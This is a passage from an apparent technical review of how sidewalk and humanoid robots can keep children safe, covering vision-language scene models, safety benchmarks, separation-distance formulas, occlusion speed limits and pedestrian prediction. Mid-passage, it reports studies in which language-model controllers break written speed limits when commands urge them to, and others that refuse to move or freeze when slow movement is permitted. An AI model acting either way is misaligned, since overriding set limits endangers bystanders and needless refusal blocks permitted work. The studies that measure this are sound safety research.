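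Fang and colleagues' system allows for the vision-language model's delay. The model picks the most considerate of three to six collision-free paths while the fast controller keeps avoiding people. The robot has moved by the time the answer arrives, so it follows whichever of its current paths is closest to the chosen one. In staged scenes with a window cleaner on a ladder, people talking, people taking photos and a line at a vending machine, the robot never entered the areas it was supposed to leave free. However, each scene had only three trials, and the model ran on a remote server.

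Fang and colleagues also report that their model has no memory, because it receives only the current image. Once the ball has rolled out of view, that image shows an empty street, with no sign that a child may follow. The model needs a short video as input, or the software has to keep the warning active for several seconds.

Errors are also common. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) asked GPT-4o what a robot should do in scenes that people had labeled with one correct action. It matched the label in 50% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and the wording of the instructions. Telling it to explain its reasoning and compete against humans raised its score on one dataset from 55% to 63%, or five more correct answers out of 60. Some mismatches may have been acceptable alternatives, and GPT-4o is now an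 old model, but a safety function should not depend on how its instructions are worded.

Newer models are better at following events over time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. In a separate test, the model located key moments in video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. If it noticed a child that late, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 1.4 m. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the same kind of stop in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

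A specification could add these models to the earlier example of a 0.5 m/s limit, again with illustrative numbers:

1. The robot travels no faster than 0.5 m/s within 3 m of any person, or of any object that is not on its map of fixed objects.
2. If the software recognizes a child, or the scene model reports signs of children, the limit applies within 6 m and stays in force for at least ten seconds after the last sign.
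3. Neither the detector nor the scene model can raise a speed limit or cancel a stop.
4. If the scene model has not answered for five seconds, the robot behaves as if children were nearby.

### Testing models on written safety rules

Developers can also give a robot's model its safety rules in plain language and test whether it follows them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests models' judgment of dangerous situations and compares sets of written rules, called constitutions. Automatically revising one computer-generated constitution raised agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%, so the wording of the rules can matter as well as the model.

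*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which turns US emergency-room reports into short written scenarios and computer-generated videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in over 90% of written scenarios but did worse on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller, faster models, the kind that could run on a robot, generally scored lower.

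In the same test, models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. In another part, models received written limits, such as the heaviest object the robot may lift, and had to point to suitable objects in a picture. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Those limits concern the robot's own body, so the result is weak evidence about bystanders, but it shows that models given a written rule can still fail to apply it to a picture.

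Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested rules much closer to the ones a bystander needs. The robot could use at most 30% of its top speed when a person was within 1 m, and it had to stop when a person was within 0.5 m. Four language models received these rules once, then handled 100 commands, some urging them to ignore the limits, along with simulated sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had few or no violations, while GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 per session. Shortening the conversation history reduced other mistakes but nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's average number of violations, from 3.8 to 7.2.

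Some models also refused to move when the rules allowed slow movement. Only Gemini consistently reduced the speed to the permitted maximum. A few lines of ordinary code would do this correctly every time, and Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving such limits to code. They still test models on numerical rules because a model that fails to follow them should not be trusted with vaguer ones, such as pausing when someone seems distracted.

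Bajrami and colleagues plan to test on a Unitree G1, a humanoid whose depth camera measures distance but has no safety rating. They say that no rule depends on the camera's accuracy, because the robot stops if the camera disconnects. But both distance rules use the camera's readings, so neither would trigger if the camera stayed connected and failed to detect a toddler.

The models of late 2026 are far more capable but still not reliably safe. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as controllers of robot arms in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Separate safety checks reduced harm for all six models. When GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, ran the checks, each took about 20 seconds. A delivery robot moving at 1.5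 m/s would travel 30 m in that time. Faster, specialized models made the checks practical for the arms.

Some of the models also became overly cautious around real people, a problem that had not appeared in similar simulated scenes. For a robot arm, this mostly means unfinished work, but a sidewalk robot that freezes whenever people are close may block a curb ramp or stop in a crosswalk. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a successor to the earlier benchmarks that also tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is useful only if the robot is already moving slowly enough to wait for the answer.

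## Speed and distance rules that hold whatever the bystander does

A robot's sensors can show where a child is, but not what the child will do next. Engineers can allow for this by assuming only that a person moves no faster than some maximum speed and may head in any direction, including straight at the robot. The robot must then keep far enough away to stop before the person could reach it.

### The separation formula

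This gap is the protective separation distance, which ISO/TS 15066 introduced for factory robots working near people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formula now sits in a normative annex of the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, so it is a requirement and not just guidance. If the robot brakes at a constant rate b, the formula is

S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + v_r² / 2b + C + Z

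- **v_h · (t_r + t_s)** is how far a person moving at speed v_h can travel while the robot reacts (t_r) and brakes to a stop (t_s = v_r / b).
- **v_r · t_r** is how far the robot travels at its speed v_r before the brakes engage.
- **v_r² / 2b** is its braking distance.
- **C** is how far part of a body can enter the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- **Z** covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

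A delivery robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s² takes 0.95 s to stop (0.2 s to react and 0.75 s to brake), and a person can approach during that time.

| Term | Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.52 m | 2.85 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Braking distance | 0.56 m | 0.56 m |
| Total before margins | about 2.4 m | about 3.7 m |

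The child runs most of the 3.7 m, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its stopping distance. Brakes twice as strong would cut the total to 2.3 m, but they could tip a tall robot over or stop it too suddenly for someone walking close behind.

Ordinary conditions can make the distance longer. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity cancels about a quarter of this robot's braking, which raises the total to about 4.6 m. The robot may also be speeding up when the child appears. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) includes this in its version of the formula. On level ground, accelerating at 1 m/s² during the reaction time would raise the total from 3.7 to 4.2 m.

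The margins also need real values. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* bases C on how far a person can be expected to reach. If the robot's scanner sits at shin height, C should also include about 30 cm for a child bending forward.

### How fast children run

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that the formula uses 1.6 m/s if a factory robot does not measure a person's speed. That is an adult's walking pace. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) note in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that the child dummy in a European emergency-braking test for cars moves even more slowly, at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), although young children can run twice as fast.

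Ljubičić, Gregorc and Petrić (2025), in *Sex- and Age-Specific Characteristics of Running Performance Assessed by OptoJump*, timed 405 kindergarten children in Croatia and Slovenia in the middle of a 10 m sprint. Three-year-olds averaged 2.8 to 2.9 m/s and six-year-olds 3.8 to 3.9 m/s. The children sprinted all-out in sneakers on a flat indoor floor, so a child on a sidewalk will often be slower. But these speeds are averages, and many children ran faster.

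A value of 3 m/s therefore describes a typical three-year-old at full speed and is too low for older children. The study did not include two-year-olds, who are probably slower. The robot in the example needs about 4.6 m for someone approaching at 3.9 m/s and 5.6 m for a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s.

### From a distance to a speed limit

The robot can also use the formula in reverse, measuring the gap and working out how fast it may go. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does this for robot arms. Solving for the robot's speed gives

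v_max = √(v_h² + (b·t_r)² + 2b·(S − C)) − v_h − b·t_r

where C now stands for all the margins together. The table uses the same brakes and reaction time as before, with no margins.

| Gap when the robot detects the person | Person stands still | Adult walks toward it at 1.6 m/s | Child runs toward it at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s | 0.17 m/s | no safe speed |
| 1 m | 1.64 m/s | 0.59 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
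| 2 m | 2.46 m/s | 1.27 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.09 m/s | 1.84 m/s | 1.20 m/s |

Suppose a parked van hides a child until the robot is 1 m away. If the child stands still, the robot can stop in time from about 1.6 m/s, which is faster than many delivery robots travel. If the child runs at the robot, the robot must already be moving slower than about 0.23 m/s to stop before they touch. The child covers the meter in a third of a second, so a robot that takes longer than that to react cannot stop in time at any speed.

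Factory systems often apply the formula through two zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where the robot runs at full speed until someone enters an outer warning zone, slows in proportion as the person gets closer, and stops when the person reaches an inner protective zone. A delivery robot could do the same. With the values above, it would start slowing at 3.7 m and stop at 0.6 m, the distance a running child travels during the robot's reaction time. Reducing speed linearly between these distances is always slightly more cautious than the formula requires.

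These numbers show a weakness in the earlier example rule, which limited the robot to 0.5 m/s within 3 m of a person. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s is already too close when a running child is 3.1 m away. Even at 0.5 m/s, it has to start braking when the child is 1.5 m away. The rule needs a larger slow zone and a separate stopping distance.

### Reachable sets and passive safety

On a sidewalk people can approach from any side, so planners use areas instead of a single distance. A reachable set is all the places someone could be after a given time. If the robot knows only a person's position and maximum speed v_h, the set is a circle whose radius grows by v_h meters every second. A plan is safe if the area the robot passes through while stopping never overlaps the area the person could have reached by then.

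Continuous tracking keeps these circles small, because each new measurement replaces a large old circle with a small new one. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robot arms using such methods can keep working with a person only about 20 cm away. That distance does not apply to a delivery robot, which takes much longer to stop than an arm making a small movement.

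A robot is in an inevitable collision state when it will hit something whatever it does next. A robot with the brakes described above is in such a state if it is moving at 2 m/s toward a wall 1 m away and has no room to turn. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) treats avoiding these states as equivalent to passive safety, the guarantee that the robot is at rest before any collision.

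The guarantee goes no further because a slow robot could not meet a rule against all contact. A child who runs twice as fast as the robot can always catch it in the open.

Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety with KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about machines and their software. In their model, the robot may always brake, but it may accelerate or choose a new curve only if the separation formula still holds afterward. The proof covers every combination of speed, braking and reaction time, which test drives could not do.

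These rules hold only if the assumed limits are right. If the designer assumes 3 m/s and a child runs at 4 m/s, the robot in the example starts braking too late and is still moving at about 0.45 m/s when they collide. Mitsch and colleagues propose software that compares the robot's measurements with the model's assumptions and stops the robot if they disagree. This helps if the child is already running some distance away, but not if the child starts running from close by.

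### What the guarantee leaves out

A passively safe robot can still be involved in a serious injury. A child who runs into a stationary robot at 3 m/s hits it almost as hard as in the fastest crash tests. People can trip over a low robot that stops abruptly in a crowd, and a robot that stops in a narrow gap can leave a child wedged between it and a wall.

Firoozi, Mir and colleagues (2022), in *OA-MPC*, a method for planning around hidden people, count a collision with a stopped robot as safe. They argue that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is unlikely to suffer a major injury and is at fault. This is reasonable for an adult at walking pace, but a three-year-old may run head first into a metal corner and could be badly hurt, whoever is at fault. Passive safety therefore needs to be combined with rounded, padded surfaces and rules about where the robot may stop.

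A stricter guarantee, passive friendly safety, also leaves the other party enough room to react and stop. For a child who is running at 3 m/s, takes half a second to react and slows at 2 m/s², this adds 3.75 m to the required distance, for a total of about 7.5 m. Few sidewalks offer that much room, and the guarantee holds only if the child tries to stop, which a toddler running to hug the robot won't do.

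Mitsch and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee for robots that cannot see in every direction. Such a robot is responsible only for people within its field of view, and anyone approaching from outside that field must keep clear. They consider this suitable for structured spaces such as roads with lanes. It is less suitable for sidewalks, where children follow close behind robots without knowing which way the sensors face.

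### Slowing, stopping, steering and reversing

Slowing early is usually the best response because it shortens both the stopping time and the braking distance. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s reduces the gap needed for a running child from 3.7 to 1.5 m. The robot also keeps moving, so it is less likely to block the path or attract a curious group than if it stopped. But it still has to stop if the child keeps coming.

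Stopping is the easiest response to verify, because a tester only has to check when the robot began to brake and where it stopped. The robot also doesn't have to guess which way the child will go.

Steering away, however, requires a guess about where the bystander will go. The example robot needs 0.75 s to stop from 1.5 m/s. If it can turn as hard as it brakes, it could instead move a little over half a meter sideways in that time. A running child can cover 2.25 m in the same time and may well turn the same way. In Knightscope's account of the Stanford collision, the robot veered to avoid the boy and he ran into it anyway.

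A swerve can also put the robot in the way of someone else. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a study of road vehicles, describes a simulated test in which a vehicle whose planner ignored hidden areas drove at full speed until a pedestrian appeared 5 m away, then steered around the pedestrian without allowing for anyone else who might have been out of sight. Steering is safer when the robot does it early and slowly.

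Reversing does little to protect a child who is running toward the robot. If the robot backs away at 0.5 m/s from a child running at 3 m/s, the closing speed falls to 2.5 m/s and the collision energy drops by about 30%. But the robot first has to stop and then accelerate backward, and by then the child has probably reached it. It also needs a full separation distance behind it, measured by sensors that cover that side. The basic model of Mitsch and colleagues only drives forward, so its proof doesn't cover reversing. A specification could reasonably allow reversing only to release someone who is trapped, and only at a crawl.

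### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power stops most wheeled robots safely, but a two-legged humanoid may collapse. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, lists the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, nearly twice the mass of a Unitree G1. Prather and Keller warn that such a robot could fall after a serious failure and trap a toddler or an older person underneath.

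Machine safety distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting power at once, bringing the machine to rest and then cutting power, and holding it still with the power on. For a humanoid near people, "stop" should normally mean the third, with both feet planted and the balance software running. The stopping time in the separation formula should then run until the robot is standing stably, which may take an extra step or two.

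A wheeled robot can be designed to end up in its safe state automatically when its computer or battery fails. But a humanoid needs its motors, battery and computer to keep working to stay safe. Prather and Keller point out that most existing robot standards assume machines that are stable without active balancing.

Until a humanoid can crouch reliably after a fault, distance is the main protection. If a 1.6 m robot takes one second to fall, a child running toward it at 3 m/s could start 4.6 m away and still be underneath when the robot lands.

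Stopping in some places can be dangerous for any robot. Mitsch and colleagues observe that a passively safe robot may stop where other people or vehicles can no longer avoid it. On a crossing, the robot could stop in front of a car. A car traveling at 50 km/h needs about 29 m to stop, assuming a reaction time of one second and braking of 6.5 m/s². The driver would have to notice a knee-high robot from that distance, possibly in the dark.

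The robot should therefore decide whether it can cross before it enters the road, for example by waiting at the curb until it has time to finish crossing, the far side is clear and no child is close enough to make it stop halfway. If a child approaches while the robot is crossing, it still has to stop, because driving into the child is worse than stopping in the road. It should then leave the road by the shortest clear route as soon as the child has moved beyond the separation distance.

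### Blind corners, doors and school gates

A robot can slow down for places where a person could be hidden, even if nobody is there. Graubohm and colleagues worked out such a limit for an automated car passing parked vehicles. It applies whenever a hidden pedestrian could step in front of the car before the car has passed. The car must then be slow enough to stop within the remaining distance Δs:

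v < √(t_r²·b² + 2b·Δs) − t_r·b

One study assumed a pedestrian moving at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking of 6.5 m/s². For a car passing 1 m from a large parked camper van, the car's speed limit dropped below 1 m/s for a short stretch. In a simulated street with three such vans and about 33 cm of clearance, the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. With the most pessimistic assumptions, including icy roads and sprinting pedestrians, it took 76 seconds.

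Graubohm and colleagues do not consider this a workable way to drive. They argue that cities must either keep people away from the edge of the road where they would be hidden from view, or openly accept that some of these collisions will happen, and that developers should not make this choice alone. The conflict is much milder for a sidewalk robot because it already moves slowly.

The same reasoning gives a simple limit for a doorway. Suppose a child can run out at speed v_h and must cover a distance d to reach the robot's path. If the robot is close to the doorway, its front gets past before the child arrives, and if it is far enough back, it can stop. In between, it may be able to do neither. That dangerous stretch disappears if

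v ≤ 2b · (d / v_h − t_r)

If a child can run out of a doorway at 3 m/s and the robot's path is 1 m from it, the robot's speed limit is 0.53 m/s. Moving the path out to 1.5 m more than doubles the limit, to 1.2 m/s. If the path is 0.6 m or less from the doorway, no speed is low enough, and the robot needs another route or a sensor that can see into the doorway. The limit keeps the robot's front from hitting the child, but the child can still run into its side.

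Driving 2 m at 0.53 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s adds about 2.4 seconds per doorway, roughly the same delay as slowing down to pass a pedestrian.

Firoozi and colleagues' robot detects hidden areas by itself. A sudden jump between two neighboring lidar distances marks the edge of something that blocks the view. Along that edge, the planner places a reachable set, the area that a hidden moving obstacle could reach. It enlarges the set for each future step and keeps the robot's path out of it. Every plan ends with a stop, so the robot can finish its last safe plan if it finds no new one. In simulations and in tests with a small wheeled robot, the method made the robot swing wide around corners.

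The simulated corner and obstacle courses assumed hidden people moving at 0.3 to 0.6 m/s, well below walking pace. The planner looked one second ahead, in which a running child covers 3 m, and the simulated corridor was 1 m wide. If the planner assumed a realistic speed for a child, the robot would have to creep around the corner or wait. The guarantee in the paper's title holds only for people who move no faster than the designer assumed. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* used 0.84 m/s for its hidden pedestrian, which is also slower than most people walk. Its planner had cut the vehicle's speed by 65% by the time the pedestrian came into view.

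Doorways are difficult even at low speeds. Mitsch and colleagues calculated speed limits for a robot that brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s² and reacts in 0.05 s. With the nearest obstacle 25 cm away, as in a doorway, the robot may travel at 0.61 m/s if the obstacle cannot move, but only at 0.12 m/s if it could approach at 1 m/s. A robot that treats a child beside a door as a fixed obstacle could go through at about five times the safe speed.

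Developers can attach limits like these to places on a map. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) found that a limit fixed to a position works better than lowering the planner's target speed, because the fixed limit slows the vehicle where the danger is rather than some way past it. For a sidewalk robot, the map could include shop doors, driveways, playground exits and school gates, with hours for those that are busy only part of the day.

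At a school gate, low speed may not be enough. If a six-year-old runs at 4 m/s and comes into view 1 m away, the example robot would have to be moving slower than 0.1 m/s. Keeping robots away while children arrive and leave, as Miami-Dade's draft ordinance would have done, is simpler and easier to check.

### The price of assuming the worst

In a crowd, the reachable sets of nearby people (everywhere they could move) soon cover the whole sidewalk, and a robot that must avoid them all freezes. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, argue that insisting on absolute safety can severely limit what a robot can do, and that designers must choose an acceptable probability of collision instead. Their system, a small drone flying around a walking person, accepted plans with a predicted collision risk of up to 1%.

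For a robot that passes hundreds of people a day, a 1% risk of collision per encounter would be far too high if the predictions were accurate and nobody moved out of the way. A designer can use probabilities to choose a route or decide when to set off, and still apply the separation formula as a fixed limit, whatever the predictions. With that limit, the robot would spend much of its time waiting in a dense crowd.

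## Predicting movement and noticing when the prediction is wrong

A robot that allows for everything the people around it could do may be unable to move on a busy sidewalk. Most people just keep walking, so a pedestrian moving steadily at 1.3 m/s will probably be about 2.6 m farther along the same line two seconds later. A robot that predicts this can use the rest of the sidewalk, but its plan then depends on the prediction being right.

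### The freezing robot problem

A simple way to predict people's movement is to assume that each person will keep walking at the same velocity. If the velocity estimate is off by 0.3 m/s, the predicted position is off by 0.3 m after one second and 1.5 m after five. The planner therefore surrounds each person with an area of uncertainty that grows with time. In a crowd, these areas merge until every path looks unsafe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. The robot may stop or swing back and forth without getting anywhere, as *Frozone* (2020) points out.

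Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not be enough, because the planner also needs a model of how people respond to the robot. If four friends walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that knows only their exact paths finds no gap between them, although they would willingly open one. It has to send the robot all the way around them. In one run in a university dining hall, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

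### Counting on people to make way

The usual remedy is to predict the robot and the people together, on the assumption that everyone helps to avoid a collision. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, did this in three steps:

1. The software generates possible paths for each person and for the robot, based on their movement so far and likely destinations, such as the pizza counter.
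2. It combines these into possible futures for the whole group. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the future's probability by 1 − α·e^(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts.
3. The robot follows its own path in the most likely future, moves one step and repeats the calculation.

The factor in step 2 is close to 1 when two people are far apart and falls as they approach each other, so the most likely futures are those in which everyone gives way a little.

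The team tested this among lunchtime crowds in the dining hall, where the robot had to travel 6 m. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of someone, neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision, and the operator had to stop it. Without the cooperation assumption, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe. With it, 28% of 89 runs were unsafe, or 19% of 108 runs when the software also considered several possible destinations for each person. A more cautious planner never needed an emergency stop, but it could not get through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square meter.

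This is good evidence that the cooperation assumption helps among university diners, although an operator still had to step in on almost one run in five. The diners also had help from signs at the doors announcing the robot and from the operator, who walked within a few meters of it. The researchers had rebuilt the robot to the size of a human torso, with a tablet for a face and a sun hat, because people in the crowd hardly noticed the original version. People have to notice a robot to cooperate with it, and a child chasing a ball may not notice one even with these measures.

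With α = 1, the formula gives zero probability to any future in which the child and the robot end up in the same place. This rules out a collision by assumption, even if the child hasn't seen the robot. Suppose the two are heading straight for each other and must move a combined 80 cm sideways to pass. If the robot moves 40 cm and relies on the child to move the other 40 cm, it will hit a child who keeps running straight.

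A child who wants to stop the robot is harder still to plan for, because the child will step into whichever gap the robot chooses. One diner did this to a robot that was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, moving around with it and always staying in front. Trautman and colleagues call this the "robot dance" and consider the constant movement useful because it shows people that the robot is trying to go somewhere. But the robot should avoid turning on the spot when children are within reach of its body.

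*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) describes software that predicts which people in a simulated crowd will adapt to the robot and which will not react to it. The simulation covers a child who has not noticed the robot, but not one who tries to get in its way.

A simpler rule is to rely on people making way only after they have started to do so. This seems practical, since in the recordings of cleaning robots in Ulm, nearly everyone who changed course did so while still more than 1.2 m away.

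### The social force model

Many predictions of pedestrian movement use the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. It treats a person as a particle under imaginary forces. One force pulls the person toward a destination, while others push them away from walls and nearby people. The sum of the forces gives the person's acceleration. Engineers can use the model to predict people's movement or to steer the robot itself, so it moves more like a pedestrian.

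*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) describes a robot that steers as if people were pushing it away. The push from a person at distance d is A·e^(−d/B), with A = 183.5 N and B = 1.9 m, which gives about 108 N at 1 m and 38 N at 3 m. The calculation is fast, and an engineer can see which force caused a turn.

The model has an obvious weakness in predicting how children move. The robot's push should be zero for a child who has not noticed the robot, and should become a pull for a child who wants to hug it. With the usual push, the model would predict that the child who wants a hug will veer away, when that child is speeding up toward the robot.

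In *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 64 papers on predicting how people move around vehicles and found that many models apply one average behavior to everybody. One of the papers simulated an "irrational childlike character" by making the pedestrian ignore the vehicle. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves out children's interest in machines.

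### Measuring confidence in a prediction

Rather than search for a model that fits everyone, a robot can check how well its model fits the person in front of it. Fisac and colleagues do this with a single number, β:

1. The software lists what the person could do next and gives each action a cost Q, such as the extra distance it adds to the walk to the presumed destination.
2. It sets the probability of each action in proportion to e^(−βQ). A high β means that the person will almost certainly choose the cheapest action, while β = 0 makes all actions equally likely.
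3. After each observation, it multiplies its belief in each value of β by the probability that this value gave to what the person did, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 100%.
4. It predicts the person's next positions using all the values of β, weighted by these beliefs, and rejects paths with too high a risk of collision.

Earlier researchers called β a person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model fits, because someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly even if the robot has no record of the spill.

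To see how fast the software's beliefs change, suppose a child can take only two actions, an expected one with cost 0 and a surprising one with cost 1, and β is either 5 or 0. The software initially assigns a 5% probability to β = 0.

| | β = 5 | β = 0 | Overall chance of a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the surprising action | 0.7% | 50% | |
| Belief at the start | 95% | 5% | 3% |
| Belief after one surprise | 20% | 80% | 40% |

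The 0.7% is e^(−5)/(1 + e^(−5)). The initial chance of a surprise is 0.95 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3%. Most of that comes from β = 0, so one surprise raises the robot's belief in β = 0 from 5% to about 80%. The predicted chance of another surprise then rises to about 40%, and the robot gives the child more room.

The result depends on what the child did before. If the child first takes five expected steps, belief in β = 0 falls to about 0.2%. An unexpected step then raises it to only 11%, and the predicted chance of another is just 6%. A toddler who walks calmly beside a parent and then darts off fits this pattern. Fisac and colleagues reduce the problem by gradually giving old observations less weight. A designer could also keep the belief in β = 0 at 5% or higher, so that calm behavior doesn't make the robot too confident.

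To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a destination the software had been given, adjusting β made little difference. When they had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the drone that adjusted β generally kept farther away from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a destination the software had not been given, it kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, but the method already assumes that people don't react, which suits a child who has not noticed the robot.

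Some of its other assumptions are less suitable. The software rates a path by its riskiest moment, not its total risk. A path with a 0.8% risk at each of five moments would pass a 1% limit, although the total risk could be as high as 4%. Fisac and colleagues accept that this is optimistic and rely on the drone to keep replanning.

Even β = 0 does not describe the worst case, because the model then assumes the person moves at random. If a child can step in four directions, the model gives only about a 0.1% chance of five steps in a row toward the robot, which is how a child running up to hug it would move.

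The greatest limitation is that the robot may not have time to react to the first unexpected movement. If a child 1 m from a robot moving at normal speed turns and runs at it, they collide before the robot can stop, even if the software detects the turn immediately. Adjusting β helps when a child is already behaving unexpectedly some distance away, but only the gap and speed set by the separation formula can help protect a child close by.

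### Training a robot to avoid unpredictable people

Many newer robots have no explicit model of pedestrians to check. They learn to move through crowds by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in simulation and receives rewards or penalties. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, made three changes to one such system, SARL:

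1. They added random movement to the simulated pedestrians, starting with none and increasing the maximum to half of a person's motion by the end of training.
2. They trained a separate network to estimate, from each person's movements, how far that person departs from standard pedestrian behavior.
3. They changed the penalty for getting too close. The required gap was 20 cm for a fully predictable person and grew with the estimate, to 70 cm for someone whose motion was half random.

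They then ran 100 simulated scenarios with up to 20 pedestrians, who followed a mixture of three movement rules. The original system had 153 collisions and the full version had 28, a drop of 82%, with almost no change in travel time. Training with random movement alone cut collisions to 39, but adding the unpredictability estimate without the new penalty raised them to 84. The estimate therefore helped only when combined with the penalty.

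The network gave high scores to people who walked straight ahead without avoiding anyone, so it might do the same for a child running after a ball. But the robot still hit someone in 11% of the scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so this figure doesn't predict how often the robot would hit people on a sidewalk, but it is far too high for the system to be the only protection.

The test on a real robot was much easier. Pohland and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small research robot, with one forward-facing camera. The "unpredictable" people stood still or stopped walking, which counted as unfamiliar because the pedestrians in training never stopped. The robot gave them more room than the original system did. The researchers did not try zigzagging or other erratic movement because the camera's view was narrow and the image processing was slow.

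They also point out that keeping a greater distance does not work in tight spaces, and suggest that the robot could change its speed instead. For children, slowing down is better in the open too, since a child running at 3 m/s covers 70 cm in less than a quarter of a second. A specification could combine this with the earlier points about cooperation, again with illustrative numbers:

1. The robot counts on a person to make way only after that person has visibly changed course.
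2. If someone is more than 0.5 m from where the software predicted one second earlier, the robot travels no faster than 0.5 m/s within 6 m of that person for the next ten seconds.
3. No prediction, however confident, shortens the protective separation distance.

A tester could check the second rule by having an actor turn suddenly and comparing the robot's log with a video.

Later systems are designed to detect a change of direction sooner. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions of 17 points on the body, because people may turn their head and shoulders before they change course. This could give the robot a little more warning, but a planter or parked car that hides a child's legs also hides some of those points.

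Robots still have difficulty with sudden movement. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) reports that its system for a robot that follows a person through a crowd is most likely to fail in dense, fast-moving crowds and when people turn suddenly or move in tight groups. Crowds at a school gate at the end of the day are often like this.

### Safety margins from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. The developer measures how far earlier predictions were from where people went, then sorts these errors by size. With 99 errors, the 90th smallest gives a 90% margin. The person's next position will be within that distance of the predicted position at least 90% of the time, so the robot keeps at least that far from the predicted position. The method works with any prediction model, even a poor one, because larger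 errors produce a larger margin.

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and it holds on average across all cases. Suppose only 2% of the recorded predictions concern children. A margin that covers 95% of all errors could then cover 97% of the errors for adults and none of the errors for children. On a street where 40% of the people are children, the same margin would cover only 58% of errors.

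A developer could calculate a separate margin for children, but a 95% margin requires at least 19 recorded errors and a 99.9% margin at least 999. Preferably, these would come from different children, because errors for the same child tend to be alike. The robot would also have to recognize each child as a child, which detectors often fail to do. Using the children's margin for everyone avoids that problem but may make the robot freeze again.

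Adaptive versions widen the margin when recent predictions have been poor and narrow it when they have been good. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such margins with a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The robot succeeded in 96.93% of runs in simulated crowds like those it had trained on, and it performed better than earlier systems when people moved at different speeds or in groups.

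Adaptive methods typically guarantee only a long-run average error rate. If predictions are wrong 10% of the time over 100 seconds, all ten seconds of errors could involve the same child. The margin also widens only after an error, so, like β, it can adjust too late when a child darts out nearby.

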